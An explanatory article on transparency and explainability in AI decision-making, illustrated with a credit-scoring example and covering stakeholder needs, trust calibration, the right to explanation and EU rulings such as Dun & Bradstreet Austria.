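# Transparency of AI decision-making as a requirement for trustworthy AI: what can be explained, and to whom

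## What it means for an AI decision to be transparent

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. Transparency here means giving people the information about an AI system or its decisions that they need for a stated purpose. An applicant who wants to appeal against a refusal needs different information from an engineer looking for a bug, so whether a system is transparent depends on who needs the information and why. Governments and standards bodies now treat transparency as one of the conditions of trustworthy AI, but they disagree on what it consists of.

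### How a model turns a case into a decision

Most of these models learn from past cases. A lender, for instance, has records of what each earlier borrower earned and owed, how often they had missed payments, and whether they repaid the loan. During training, a program adjusts the numbers, called weights, in a formula until the formula's output matches what happened in those cases as closely as possible. When a new person applies, the lender enters the same kinds of facts about them, called inputs, into the formula. The formula produces a score or a probability, and a rule the lender has chosen turns this output into a yes or a no.

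A very small model of this kind might be a scorecard with three inputs:

score = 50 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two missed payments. Her score is 50 + 30 − 12 − 20 = 48, so the lender refuses her.

Anyone with the formula and a pencil can check that result. The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow all of its workings. Many models in use are not interpretable. A neural network can have millions or billions of weights arranged in layers, with each layer processing the output of the one before, and usually no single weight has a meaning as plain as "ten points off for each missed payment". A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps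 them secret.

Those two causes call for different remedies. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell added another and distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is complexity, by which Burrell meant the mismatch between how a learned model combines a very large number of inputs and how people reason. Her examples included a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

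Ana could run into any of the three. If the lender keeps its formula secret, even a scorecard with three inputs is a black box to her, and publishing the formula would solve that. If the lender publishes the formula as program code, she may need someone to explain it in words. But if the lender replaces the scorecard with a large neural network, neither publication nor an explanation of the code will help her much, since even the engineers who built the network cannot fully follow how it works. Most technical research on explanation is about this last case, while many complaints from the public are about secrecy.

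### Disclosure, documentation and explanation

Transparency can mean at least three things that a lender could do for Ana. It could tell her that a model scored her application, which is disclosure. It could publish documentation of the system, covering who built it, for what purpose, from which past loans, how often it errs and on whom. Developers have standard formats for this, such as model cards, which report a trained model's performance, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Or the lender could give her an explanation of why the model behaves as it does or why it gave her a score of 48.

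An organisation can tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, explain to an auditor how the system gets from inputs to outputs, or give access to information about the model and its training data. It can do any one of these without the others, and *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) treats them as separate tasks that each call for their own approach. A lender that prints "we use automated scoring" at the foot of every letter has disclosed how it makes decisions in general, but Ana still doesn't know why it refused her. Publishing everything may not help her either. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) counts the release of code as a form of transparency but notes that it would give most users no intelligible explanation, because they can't work out from raw code and data how the system might benefit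 or harm them.

Researchers define transparency differently. Bhatt and colleagues use it as a broad term that covers explanations of individual features as well as documentation and code. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) treats explainability and transparency as separate concepts. Explainability concerns how a model makes its decisions, while transparency concerns disclosing information about the whole life of the system, from data collection to operation. The first, broader usage is more convenient here because it lets us ask which of the three things would meet any given demand for transparency.

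Transparency became a standard requirement in the spring of 2019. On 8 April, a group of experts advising the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which include transparency among seven requirements. Six weeks later, ministers of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and transparency and explainability form one of its five principles. The G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it that June, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counted 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, as endorsers by the time of a 2024 revision. The European guidelines call for transparency about the data, the system and the business model behind it, with explanations adapted to the person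 concerned. The OECD principle calls for plain information on the factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, puts disclosure of AI use first, generally excludes source code and proprietary datasets, and warns that requiring explainability may reduce some systems' accuracy. Genovesi and colleagues compared seven such documents, including the European guidelines, a different OECD text and the EU's AI Act, and found that no two had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All seven hold that the information must suit its audience, but only four name testing or auditing bodies as an audience, and only two clearly provide for regulators.

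Given that disagreement, two lenders could both call their scoring transparent, one for publishing a model card and the other for sending each applicant a list of reasons, and each could cite a respectable document in support. Some of these demands have since become legal duties, but it is still hard to tell from the words "transparent" and "explainable" alone what Ana should receive.

### Explaining the model and explaining one decision

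An explanation can cover a single output or a model's behaviour across all cases. The second kind is called a global explanation. For the scorecard, the global explanation is its weights: every thousand of income adds one point, every thousand of debt subtracts one, and every missed payment subtracts ten. The same weights apply to Ana and every other applicant, and a developer or auditor would want them to look for a fault in the scoring as a whole.

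A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output for one case. Ana's question is a local one, and answering it takes something the formula does not supply, namely a point of comparison. Suppose the lender compares her with a reference applicant who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no missed payments, and who therefore scores 80. Ana's score is 32 points lower, and each input accounts for part of the gap:

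| Input | Reference applicant | Ana | Effect on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Debt | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 2 | −20 |
| Score | 80 | 48 | −32 |

Researchers call this kind of local explanation a feature attribution because it attributes a share of the output to each input (or "feature"). Here the missed payments account for most of the output, income for much less, and debt for hardly any.

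The shares depend on whom the lender compares Ana with. If the lender had compared her with somebody who only just passes, say with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one missed payment, income would account for no points, debt again for two and missed payments for ten. Both accounts are correct, but they would give Ana different ideas about whether her income was a problem. So a list of reasons is incomplete unless the lender also says whom it compared her with.

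With the scorecard, the local explanation follows from the global one by subtraction, because each input adds or removes the same number of points whatever the other inputs are. Suppose instead that a model counts debt against people only if their income is below 35 and they have missed a payment in the past year. Debt no longer has one weight, and a general statement about its effect would be wrong for many applicants. A person can still follow one such rule, or ten, but not the thousands of overlapping rules that some models learn. For such models, researchers have developed separate methods that produce explanations after the fact, known as post hoc explanations, but there is dispute about how well these match what the model actually does.

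Local explanations, which account for individual predictions, have had more attention where members of the public are concerned. Bhatt and colleagues concentrated on them because they are typically the form of transparency most relevant to end users. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) makes a similar division, with global explanations for developers who debug or audit a model and local ones for explaining why it made a specific decision.

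Some people use the word "explanation" more broadly. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, starts from the dictionary sense of details or reasons that make something clear, and lists six types. One, the rationale explanation, is roughly what Ana gets from the table above. The other five are in large part documentation of who is responsible for the decision, what data went into it, and what the organisation has done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's impact.

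Ana now knows that her two missed payments lowered her score by 20 points, but she doesn't know whether ten points each is a reasonable deduction. That depends on how often people with missed payments went on to default. An explanation can be accurate even if the model predicts badly or treats some group of applicants unfairly. Finding those problems requires looking at the model's record as well as its formula.

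### Trust and trustworthiness

Both the European guidelines and the OECD principles present transparency as part of "trustworthy AI", and it is easy to slide from there to the idea that transparency succeeds when people trust AI more. That runs together two different things. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. As Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, put the distinction, trust is a psychological state of the user, whereas trustworthiness consists of properties of the system such as its competence and reliability. ("XAI" is the usual abbreviation for explainable AI.)

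*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact account of trust, with credit scoring as its main example. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people trust a system only if it could let them down and they accept being vulnerable to it. A loan officer who relies on a credit score risks the applicant defaulting. An applicant who has a choice about using the system risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate than she deserves. One of them can therefore trust the score while the other does not. Trust must also be in something specific, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. For example, a loan officer may trust a model to rank applicants by their risk of default without trusting it to treat two neighbourhoods alike.

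They add a thought experiment to show what an explanation could contribute. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip, but is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a user can tell when to believe the model, even though its accuracy has not changed. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means being able to anticipate where it will be right and where it will be wrong, which is much more useful than feeling generally confident in it.

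*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out four possible situations in a two-by-two table, according to whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. Trust is warranted when the system deserves it, and distrust is warranted when it does not. The other two combinations are unwarranted. If the lender's model is poor, anything that raises the loan officer's trust in it does harm, because more bad decisions go through unchecked. Researchers describe the proper goal as calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do. The corresponding behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

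The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the same argument about public life, without reference to AI. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called the common aim of having more trust misconceived, noting that the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. According to the transcript on VoiceTube, she said "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and recommended trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". Placing trust well takes evidence about the particular case. According to Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, surveys of people's attitudes supply no useful evidence about trustworthiness, because people are often suspicious of those who deserve trust and too ready to believe those who do not.

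Transparency could help by giving people evidence for deciding whether to trust an AI system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that even a perfectly safe system will be either blindly accepted or rejected outright if nobody affected by it understands it. That seems overstated, since many people rely sensibly on lifts and vaccines they could not explain, but trust does go wrong in those two ways. Explanations could also reassure people without helping them judge the system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and so relied on the AI more. If this is common, a lender that attached a table of reasons to every score could make its staff more trusting without improving its decisions. Finding out whether it is common requires experiments, because surveys that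 ask people whether they would like explanations don't measure how explanations affect their reliance on AI.

### Four views of what transparency requires

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what organisations should do when they use models to make decisions about others. One view is that organisations owe the people affected reasons that let them understand and challenge a decision. Another is that organisations may use complex models so long as separate methods can explain the outputs afterwards. A more sceptical view is that a system's performance in tests matters most, and that explanation is secondary or even a distraction. The most demanding view is that organisations should make important decisions using only models that people can read, as Ana could read the scorecard.

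## Who asks for explanations, and what each group needs to know

Several people besides Ana might want to know why she scored 48, each for a different reason. They include the engineer who trained the scoring model, the manager who approved it, the loan officer who told her she had been refused, and the official who hears her complaint.

### What each group wants to do

Developers mostly want to find faults. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to around twenty data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. These data scientists wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether incoming cases had drifted away from the ones the model had learned from. These questions are about the model as a whole, so they call for a global explanation, but a local one can give the first sign of a problem. At one company that analyses video of drivers'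 faces, engineers had separate detectors for smiles and raised cheeks, and found that the cheek detector relied on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the detector had learned the wrong sign, which a list of reasons written for customers would probably not have revealed.

The deployer's managers decide whether to use a model and are accountable for it afterwards. Bhatt and colleagues found that internal risk and legal teams review the models at financial firms. One of the teams' tests is to change the inputs slightly and see whether the output changes sharply. If another thousand of debt lowered an applicant's score by thirty points instead of one, Ana's lender would have good reason not to deploy the model. Managers need global explanations and error rates, because they can learn very little about the next ten thousand applicants from the reasons for Ana's refusal.

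A loan officer or a doctor has to decide whether to rely on a particular output, which calls for a local explanation. An officer who sees that missed payments lowered Ana's score by 20 points can ask her about them, and may learn that her bank recorded them by mistake. Professionals also need to know where a model tends to go wrong. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) cites interviews in which doctors asked about a tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them, and others in which intensive-care and emergency doctors wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Some professionals have no decision to make. In a loan example, *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines et al., 2018) treats the staff who meet applicants as messengers, because more senior employees have already set the rules. An explanation would help these staff answer Ana's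 questions, but they could not act on it.

Affected people may want to understand a decision, challenge it or do better next time, and the same explanation does not serve all three purposes. Compared with the reference applicant, Ana lost 20 points for missed payments and only 2 for debt. She needs this breakdown if she thinks the record of missed payments is wrong. But it could mislead her if the record is right and she wants to apply again. She cannot undo the missed payments, but if she cleared her whole debt of 12, her score would rise to 60 and the lender would approve her. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change.

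Auditors and regulators check whether a system is lawful, for instance whether it treats men and women alike. To do this, they need a global explanation and the system's record across many cases. An ombudsman investigating Ana's complaint also needs a local explanation that describes the model as it was on the day it scored her. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the lender must then either store each decision with its explanation or be able to produce an identical explanation later. Frequent retraining makes this harder. A respondent quoted by Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky in *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023) said that builders may retrain models daily or hourly, and even more often in financial services.

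| Who asks | Purpose | Kind of explanation | Useful in Ana's case | Of little use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Global, with local ones as samples | Whether ten points per missed payment matches how often such borrowers default | The refusal letter |
| Lender's manager | Decide whether to use the model, and answer for it | Global | Error rates, and how far scores move when an input changes slightly | The reasons for one refusal |
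| Loan officer | Decide whether to rely on this score | Local, plus known weaknesses | That missed payments account for 20 of the 32 points she lost, and for which applicants the model often errs | The weights of a neural network |
| Ana | Understand, contest or reapply | Local | Which payments she is supposed to have missed, and that clearing her debt would bring her to 60 | Program code, average accuracy |
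| Auditor or regulator | Check that the system is lawful | Global, plus stored local ones for complaints | Refusal and error rates by group, and the version of the model that scored her | A leaflet for customers |

The table leaves out the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model. Tomsett and colleagues call them data-subjects and note that they may not know the system exists. If one of them asked the lender to delete her records, a neural network's weights would stay the same until somebody retrained it, and she might want to know that before she asked.

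### Sorting people by role or by knowledge

The table sorts people by role, as do Tomsett and colleagues, who distinguish six roles: the creators of a system, its operators, the executors who make decisions with its help, decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. One person can have several roles at once. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, use three: builders, breakers and consumers.

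Suresh and colleagues object that classifying people by role confuses what they want with what they know. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic tool, but they need different explanations because only the doctor has studied medicine. Suresh and colleagues also object to ranking people from novice to expert, because this overlooks what people know from experience. Members of the public can sometimes spot an error that the developers have missed, and a lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision about somebody else. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal, practical or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. They group needs by how specific they are, into two broad goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives (such as debugging a model or contesting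 a decision) and five concrete tasks. They applied the scheme to 58 papers and were able to describe the people and needs in all of them.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, are closer to Tomsett. They review what the main classes of stakeholders want from explanations, treating each person as a representative of a class because nobody could study every individual. They complain that in much of the earlier work, researchers developed new methods without checking whether these met anybody's needs.

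Suresh and colleagues seem right about how to word an explanation, but less so about what it should contain. An applicant who happens to be a statistician can read a formula that Ana can't, but if the lender has recorded a payment wrongly, both of them need to know which one. What the lender must be able to tell people depends mostly on their role, and how to word it depends on their knowledge. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) starts from the role. It derives a list of "legitimate questions" from each role's rights and duties, and calls a system transparent to a role if that role has enough access to the system to answer them. It deliberately sets aside whether people would understand the answers. That still has to be addressed in practice because, as *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) warns, even an accurate account of a model may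 be incomprehensible to people who know little about AI.

### Who gets explanations in practice

For the main part of their study, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly thirty people from about twenty organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice. Engineers were the most common audience for explanations, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight deployed uses the study lists as examples, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected. Nobody reported deploying global explanations, even though they would be useful to developers and risk analysts.

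One firm in the study supplied feature attributions for credit models to financial institutions. Risk analysts checked them before launch, and loan officers and other decision-makers could also see them. Customer support staff could use them to answer queries. The institutions did not show them to applicants, though the firm hoped they eventually would. Interviewees gave several reasons for withholding explanations, including that they often contradicted what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model relied on an accidental correlation, and that some kinds took too long to compute while a customer waited.

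These were mostly organisations with an interest in good practice, so we can't tell from the interviews how common explanations are in business generally. Other organisations probably do less. The same limitation applies to Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky's study for the Mozilla Foundation, which surveyed 52 builders of AI systems, all of whom already worked on transparency, and interviewed seven more. The survey respondents said they gave their clients reports on past decisions, breakdowns of a decision by factor and descriptions of the data. Only one person answered the question about what they gave affected people, and said only that such a person generally "cannot debug a system". None of the 26 people who took that part of the survey described any current way of informing regulators, journalists or campaign groups.

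A blank answer is weak evidence, and only 19 people finished all 48 questions. But the questions about current practice came early, when more than two dozen people were still taking part, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the blank answers. Of the 19 builders who said whether they trusted methods for interpreting a model's behaviour, none trusted them fully and about twelve distrusted them outright.

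Legal compliance was among the motives these builders mentioned least, but Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky expected that to change as European law took effect. Australia has required its federal departments and agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, many of these statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary from an Australian research centre.

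Bano and Zowghi (2026), in *AI Transparency*, examined whom 92 of the statements serve, sorting possible readers by how much risk they bear, how much control they have over decisions, how involved they are and what they need to know. Most agencies complied with the formal structure, and agencies consistently met the criteria that serve readers with a lot of control. The criteria that matter most to people with high exposure and little control were fewer, and agencies addressed them in less depth. Bano and Zowghi call this a "transparency illusion" because the documents are compliant but the people with most at stake learn least from them. Part of the problem is the government's criteria, so stricter enforcement would not be enough to fix it. The study covers only published documents, and an agency with a poor statement could still give good reasons to the individuals it refuses.

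Organisations can also suffer from a lack of transparency. For *Trust and transparency in AI*, McCormack and Huyskes (2026) conducted structured interviews with 15 industry professionals and reviewed the literature on each main finding. They conclude that a lack of transparency, unclear rules and rushed adoption make it harder for companies to manage risks, comply with the law and hold anyone accountable. Fifteen interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are.

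### Overload, secrecy and gaming

A lender shouldn't simply publish everything and let people pick out what they need, partly because most of them wouldn't have the time. An auditor may want test results for every group of applicants and every version of the model, and Ana would have to search through all of that to find the two payments that matter to her. One builder in the Mozilla study thought affected people could perhaps cope with this for a single system, but not once every service uses AI and sends them information about it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky compare the risk to the weariness caused by cookie banners. They suggest delegating some of the checking, much as car buyers leave crash safety to regulators. Delegation makes sense for checking whether the scoring is lawful, but it works less well for the facts of a case, because Ana is the person most likely to know whether she missed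 those payments.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Builders in the same survey worried about intellectual property, and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky reply that transparency means explaining an algorithm, not disclosing it. But explaining a simple model may also disclose it. Ana can calculate all three weights from her comparison with the reference applicant by dividing each effect by the difference in the input (20 points for two missed payments makes ten each). She can then work backwards from her score to the starting figure of 50, so one complete explanation gives her the entire scorecard. A single explanation reveals much less about a neural network, but Bhatt and colleagues note that outsiders can use explanations to learn about a model or the data behind it, and three organisations in their study raised privacy concerns. If a lender explained Ana's refusal by pointing to similar borrowers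 who had defaulted, it might also reveal information about their finances.

People can also use an explanation to game the system, by changing an input without changing what it is meant to measure. If Ana learns that she would pass with no debt, she could borrow 12 from a cousin, pay off the debt on her record and reach a score of 60, while still owing just as much as before. So the lender has some reason to hide how debt affects the score, but little reason to hide the effect of missed payments, which she can't erase and which it wants her to avoid. Gaming is the greatest concern when the affected person may be an adversary. One builder in the Mozilla survey, who worked on fraud detection, said that explaining why the system had blocked a transaction would also show fraudsters how it catches them.

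Tomsett and colleagues propose giving each role a different level of access. For example, an auditor could inspect the whole model in confidence, while an applicant like Ana would receive only information about her own case. This would protect the lender's secrets and give Ana less to read. But she would have to rely on the auditor for anything her own case can't show, such as whether the lender refuses people from her neighbourhood more often than it should. The lender would also decide who sees what, unless a law or a regulator did.

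### When the supplier holds the evidence

So far, Ana's lender has been able to consult its own formula. But a deployer that buys its system from a supplier may be unable to answer a question even if it wants to.

Brännström and colleagues studied a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool, which interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. They mapped the steps the municipality took to fill senior positions and how the tool would change them. Software scores most candidates, but the supplier sends a minority to outsourced human scorers, and the municipality could not tell from the output which candidates these were. This matters because the human scorers take earlier answers into account when they mark later ones, while the software marks each answer separately. Brännström and colleagues imagine a rejected candidate who gave hostile replies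 to two questions and very good answers to sixteen others, yet got low marks throughout. An official hearing the appeal would see that something was odd, but could not tell whether a person had held the hostile replies against the candidate or the software had scored the good answers wrongly.

What the municipality could explain also depended on how it used the supplier's tool. If the tool only took in applications and screened out people without the basic requirements, and staff scored everyone else, the hiring manager could still answer the question "Can I take responsibility for this decision?" If the same tool's ranking eliminated candidates before any staff member had seen them, the manager could not answer that question for those candidates.

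The old process also had gaps. Staff chose the shortlist in meetings that left no formal record, so the personnel manager could not reconstruct their decisions. The tool would have been a slight improvement in this respect because it at least kept the scores. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements about a single case, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. Because of the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the supplier now tells it which candidates a person has scored.

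## The view that people affected by a decision are owed its reasons

An organisation that explains its decisions out of prudence or courtesy can stop whenever explaining becomes inconvenient. Some philosophers think this leaves too much to the organisation's goodwill, and argue that people have a right to the reasons for important decisions about them. European law has moved much closer to this view over the past decade.

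### Why people need reasons

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing schoolteachers and help officials decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a colleague, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) compares such cases to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. K. can't avoid punishment by obeying the rules, because he doesn't know them, and he can't show that anyone has made a mistake.

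Vredenburgh says K. lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to present one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This is partly forward-looking, since Ana can prepare to reapply for her loan only if she knows which factors the lender considers. It also has a backward-looking part. To get a wrongly recorded payment removed, she has to know that it counted against her. The forward-looking part depends on the backward-looking one, because there is little point in spending a year paying off a debt if the lender may refuse her again over an error she can't discover. People also need to know the rules to have a say in what the rules should be.

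Vredenburgh sets three conditions for a right to explanation. The right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable. She thinks the interest is weighty enough in institutions that have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers and lenders. The right does not apply when the stakes are low, such as when a decision causes only inconvenience.

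Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations and not only evidence of wrongdoing, even if evidence is easier to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have understood the significance of the same evidence without what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for having it. She thinks people also need a causal explanation so that they can plan, which sets out what they would have to do to satisfy the rule.

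The condition on cost is the hardest to meet. A short explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be useful only to experts, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, along with free expert help in using it, much as caseworkers help people deal with a welfare office. Her example is the Australian government's automated system for recovering welfare payments, known as Robodebt. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had no work. Once the method was public, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

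That example favours Vredenburgh's argument, because one simple rule caused the errors and a neural network may not contain any such rule. She accepts that some systems can be described only very abstractly and somewhat inaccurately. She concludes that an institution should not use such a system to distribute serious harms or entitlements if people have no opportunity to understand how to satisfy it. If the system distributes benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations, provided that all competitors are equally well placed to use them.

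### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues for a similar duty on different grounds. AI systems give some people power over others, and Lazar holds that even those who use such power well must use it legitimately, which means following proper procedures, and must have the authority to use it. In a democracy that authority comes from the public. Lazar argues that the public can't grant or withdraw it without being able to tell how officials and companies use their power. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't verify that she is a constable, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey.

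On this argument, the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, and to Ana as one member of it. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to explain any of them when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. He does not ask for the mathematics of a neural network. Because the explanation is owed primarily to the community, an organisation can explain a sensitive system to the public's representatives in confidence, which gives Lazar an answer to the worry about gaming.

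Lazar's strictest standards apply to those who govern, meaning those who set and enforce an institution's norms. Government agencies do this, and he argues that social media platforms do too. It is less clear that a medium-sized lender like Ana's does, so Vredenburgh's argument probably supports her claim better.

The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation, arguing that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. Vredenburgh concedes some of this. Explaining to someone why an office refused them benefits can't help them overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process, and making a scarce good less scarce is sometimes better than advising everybody on how to compete for it.

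### The dispute over European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

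Neither article mentions a right to explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides the interpretation of the law but is not binding by itself. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nonetheless read the GDPR as creating a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed, and that people could expect only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is hardly meaningful unless it helps people exercise their other rights.

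National courts had to decide cases in the meantime. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases, and that an Austrian court took a similar position. If Ana's lender used the scorecard, these weights would be enough for her, because she could do the subtraction herself. With a neural network, she would learn which inputs matter on average but might still not know why the lender refused her.

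It was also unclear who had to explain a decision. Lenders often buy scores from an agency, which could say that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Górski's summary of the ruling, producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

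### The refusal of a ten-euro phone contract

The dispute over explanation itself reached the Court in the case of CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile phone operator refused to give her a €10-a-month contract or extend one, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

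The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that telling her so little breached the GDPR. The judgment became final, but the agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court.

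That court noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit standing, yet the assessment sent to the phone operator had led to a refusal. If she could not check what the agency told her, any company could satisfy the law with false information. A court-appointed expert listed what she would need: the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her verify all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose trade secrets and other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how far the right went.

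The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The Court reasoned that this right is meant to help people use Article 22, which lets them express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. This is close to Vredenburgh's argument about correcting mistakes, although the Court based its reasoning on the text and aims of the GDPR.

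The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that one acceptable explanation would be to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

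The Court also dealt with the two conflicting assessments. CK can use her ordinary right of access to obtain the credit profile that the agency produced for the phone operator. If that profile differs from the score the agency sent her, the agency must explain how it arrived at the profile.

Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. A lender can still keep its formula from Ana, but it can no longer decide alone whether it needs to. The Court left the outcome for CK to the court in Vienna because it interprets EU law and does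 not decide the dispute itself (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

The ruling covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer looked at Ana's score, spoke to her and reached his own conclusion, the lender could argue that this right did not apply. The SCHUFA judgment makes that argument harder for a lender that nearly always follows the score.

### Newer duties in Europe

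Two newer EU laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part. One is the AI Act, whose Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that score borrowers or select job applicants. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, interpret this to mean that the explanations should enable people to exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also note that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an average customer,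 which would reduce the burden that worried Vredenburgh.

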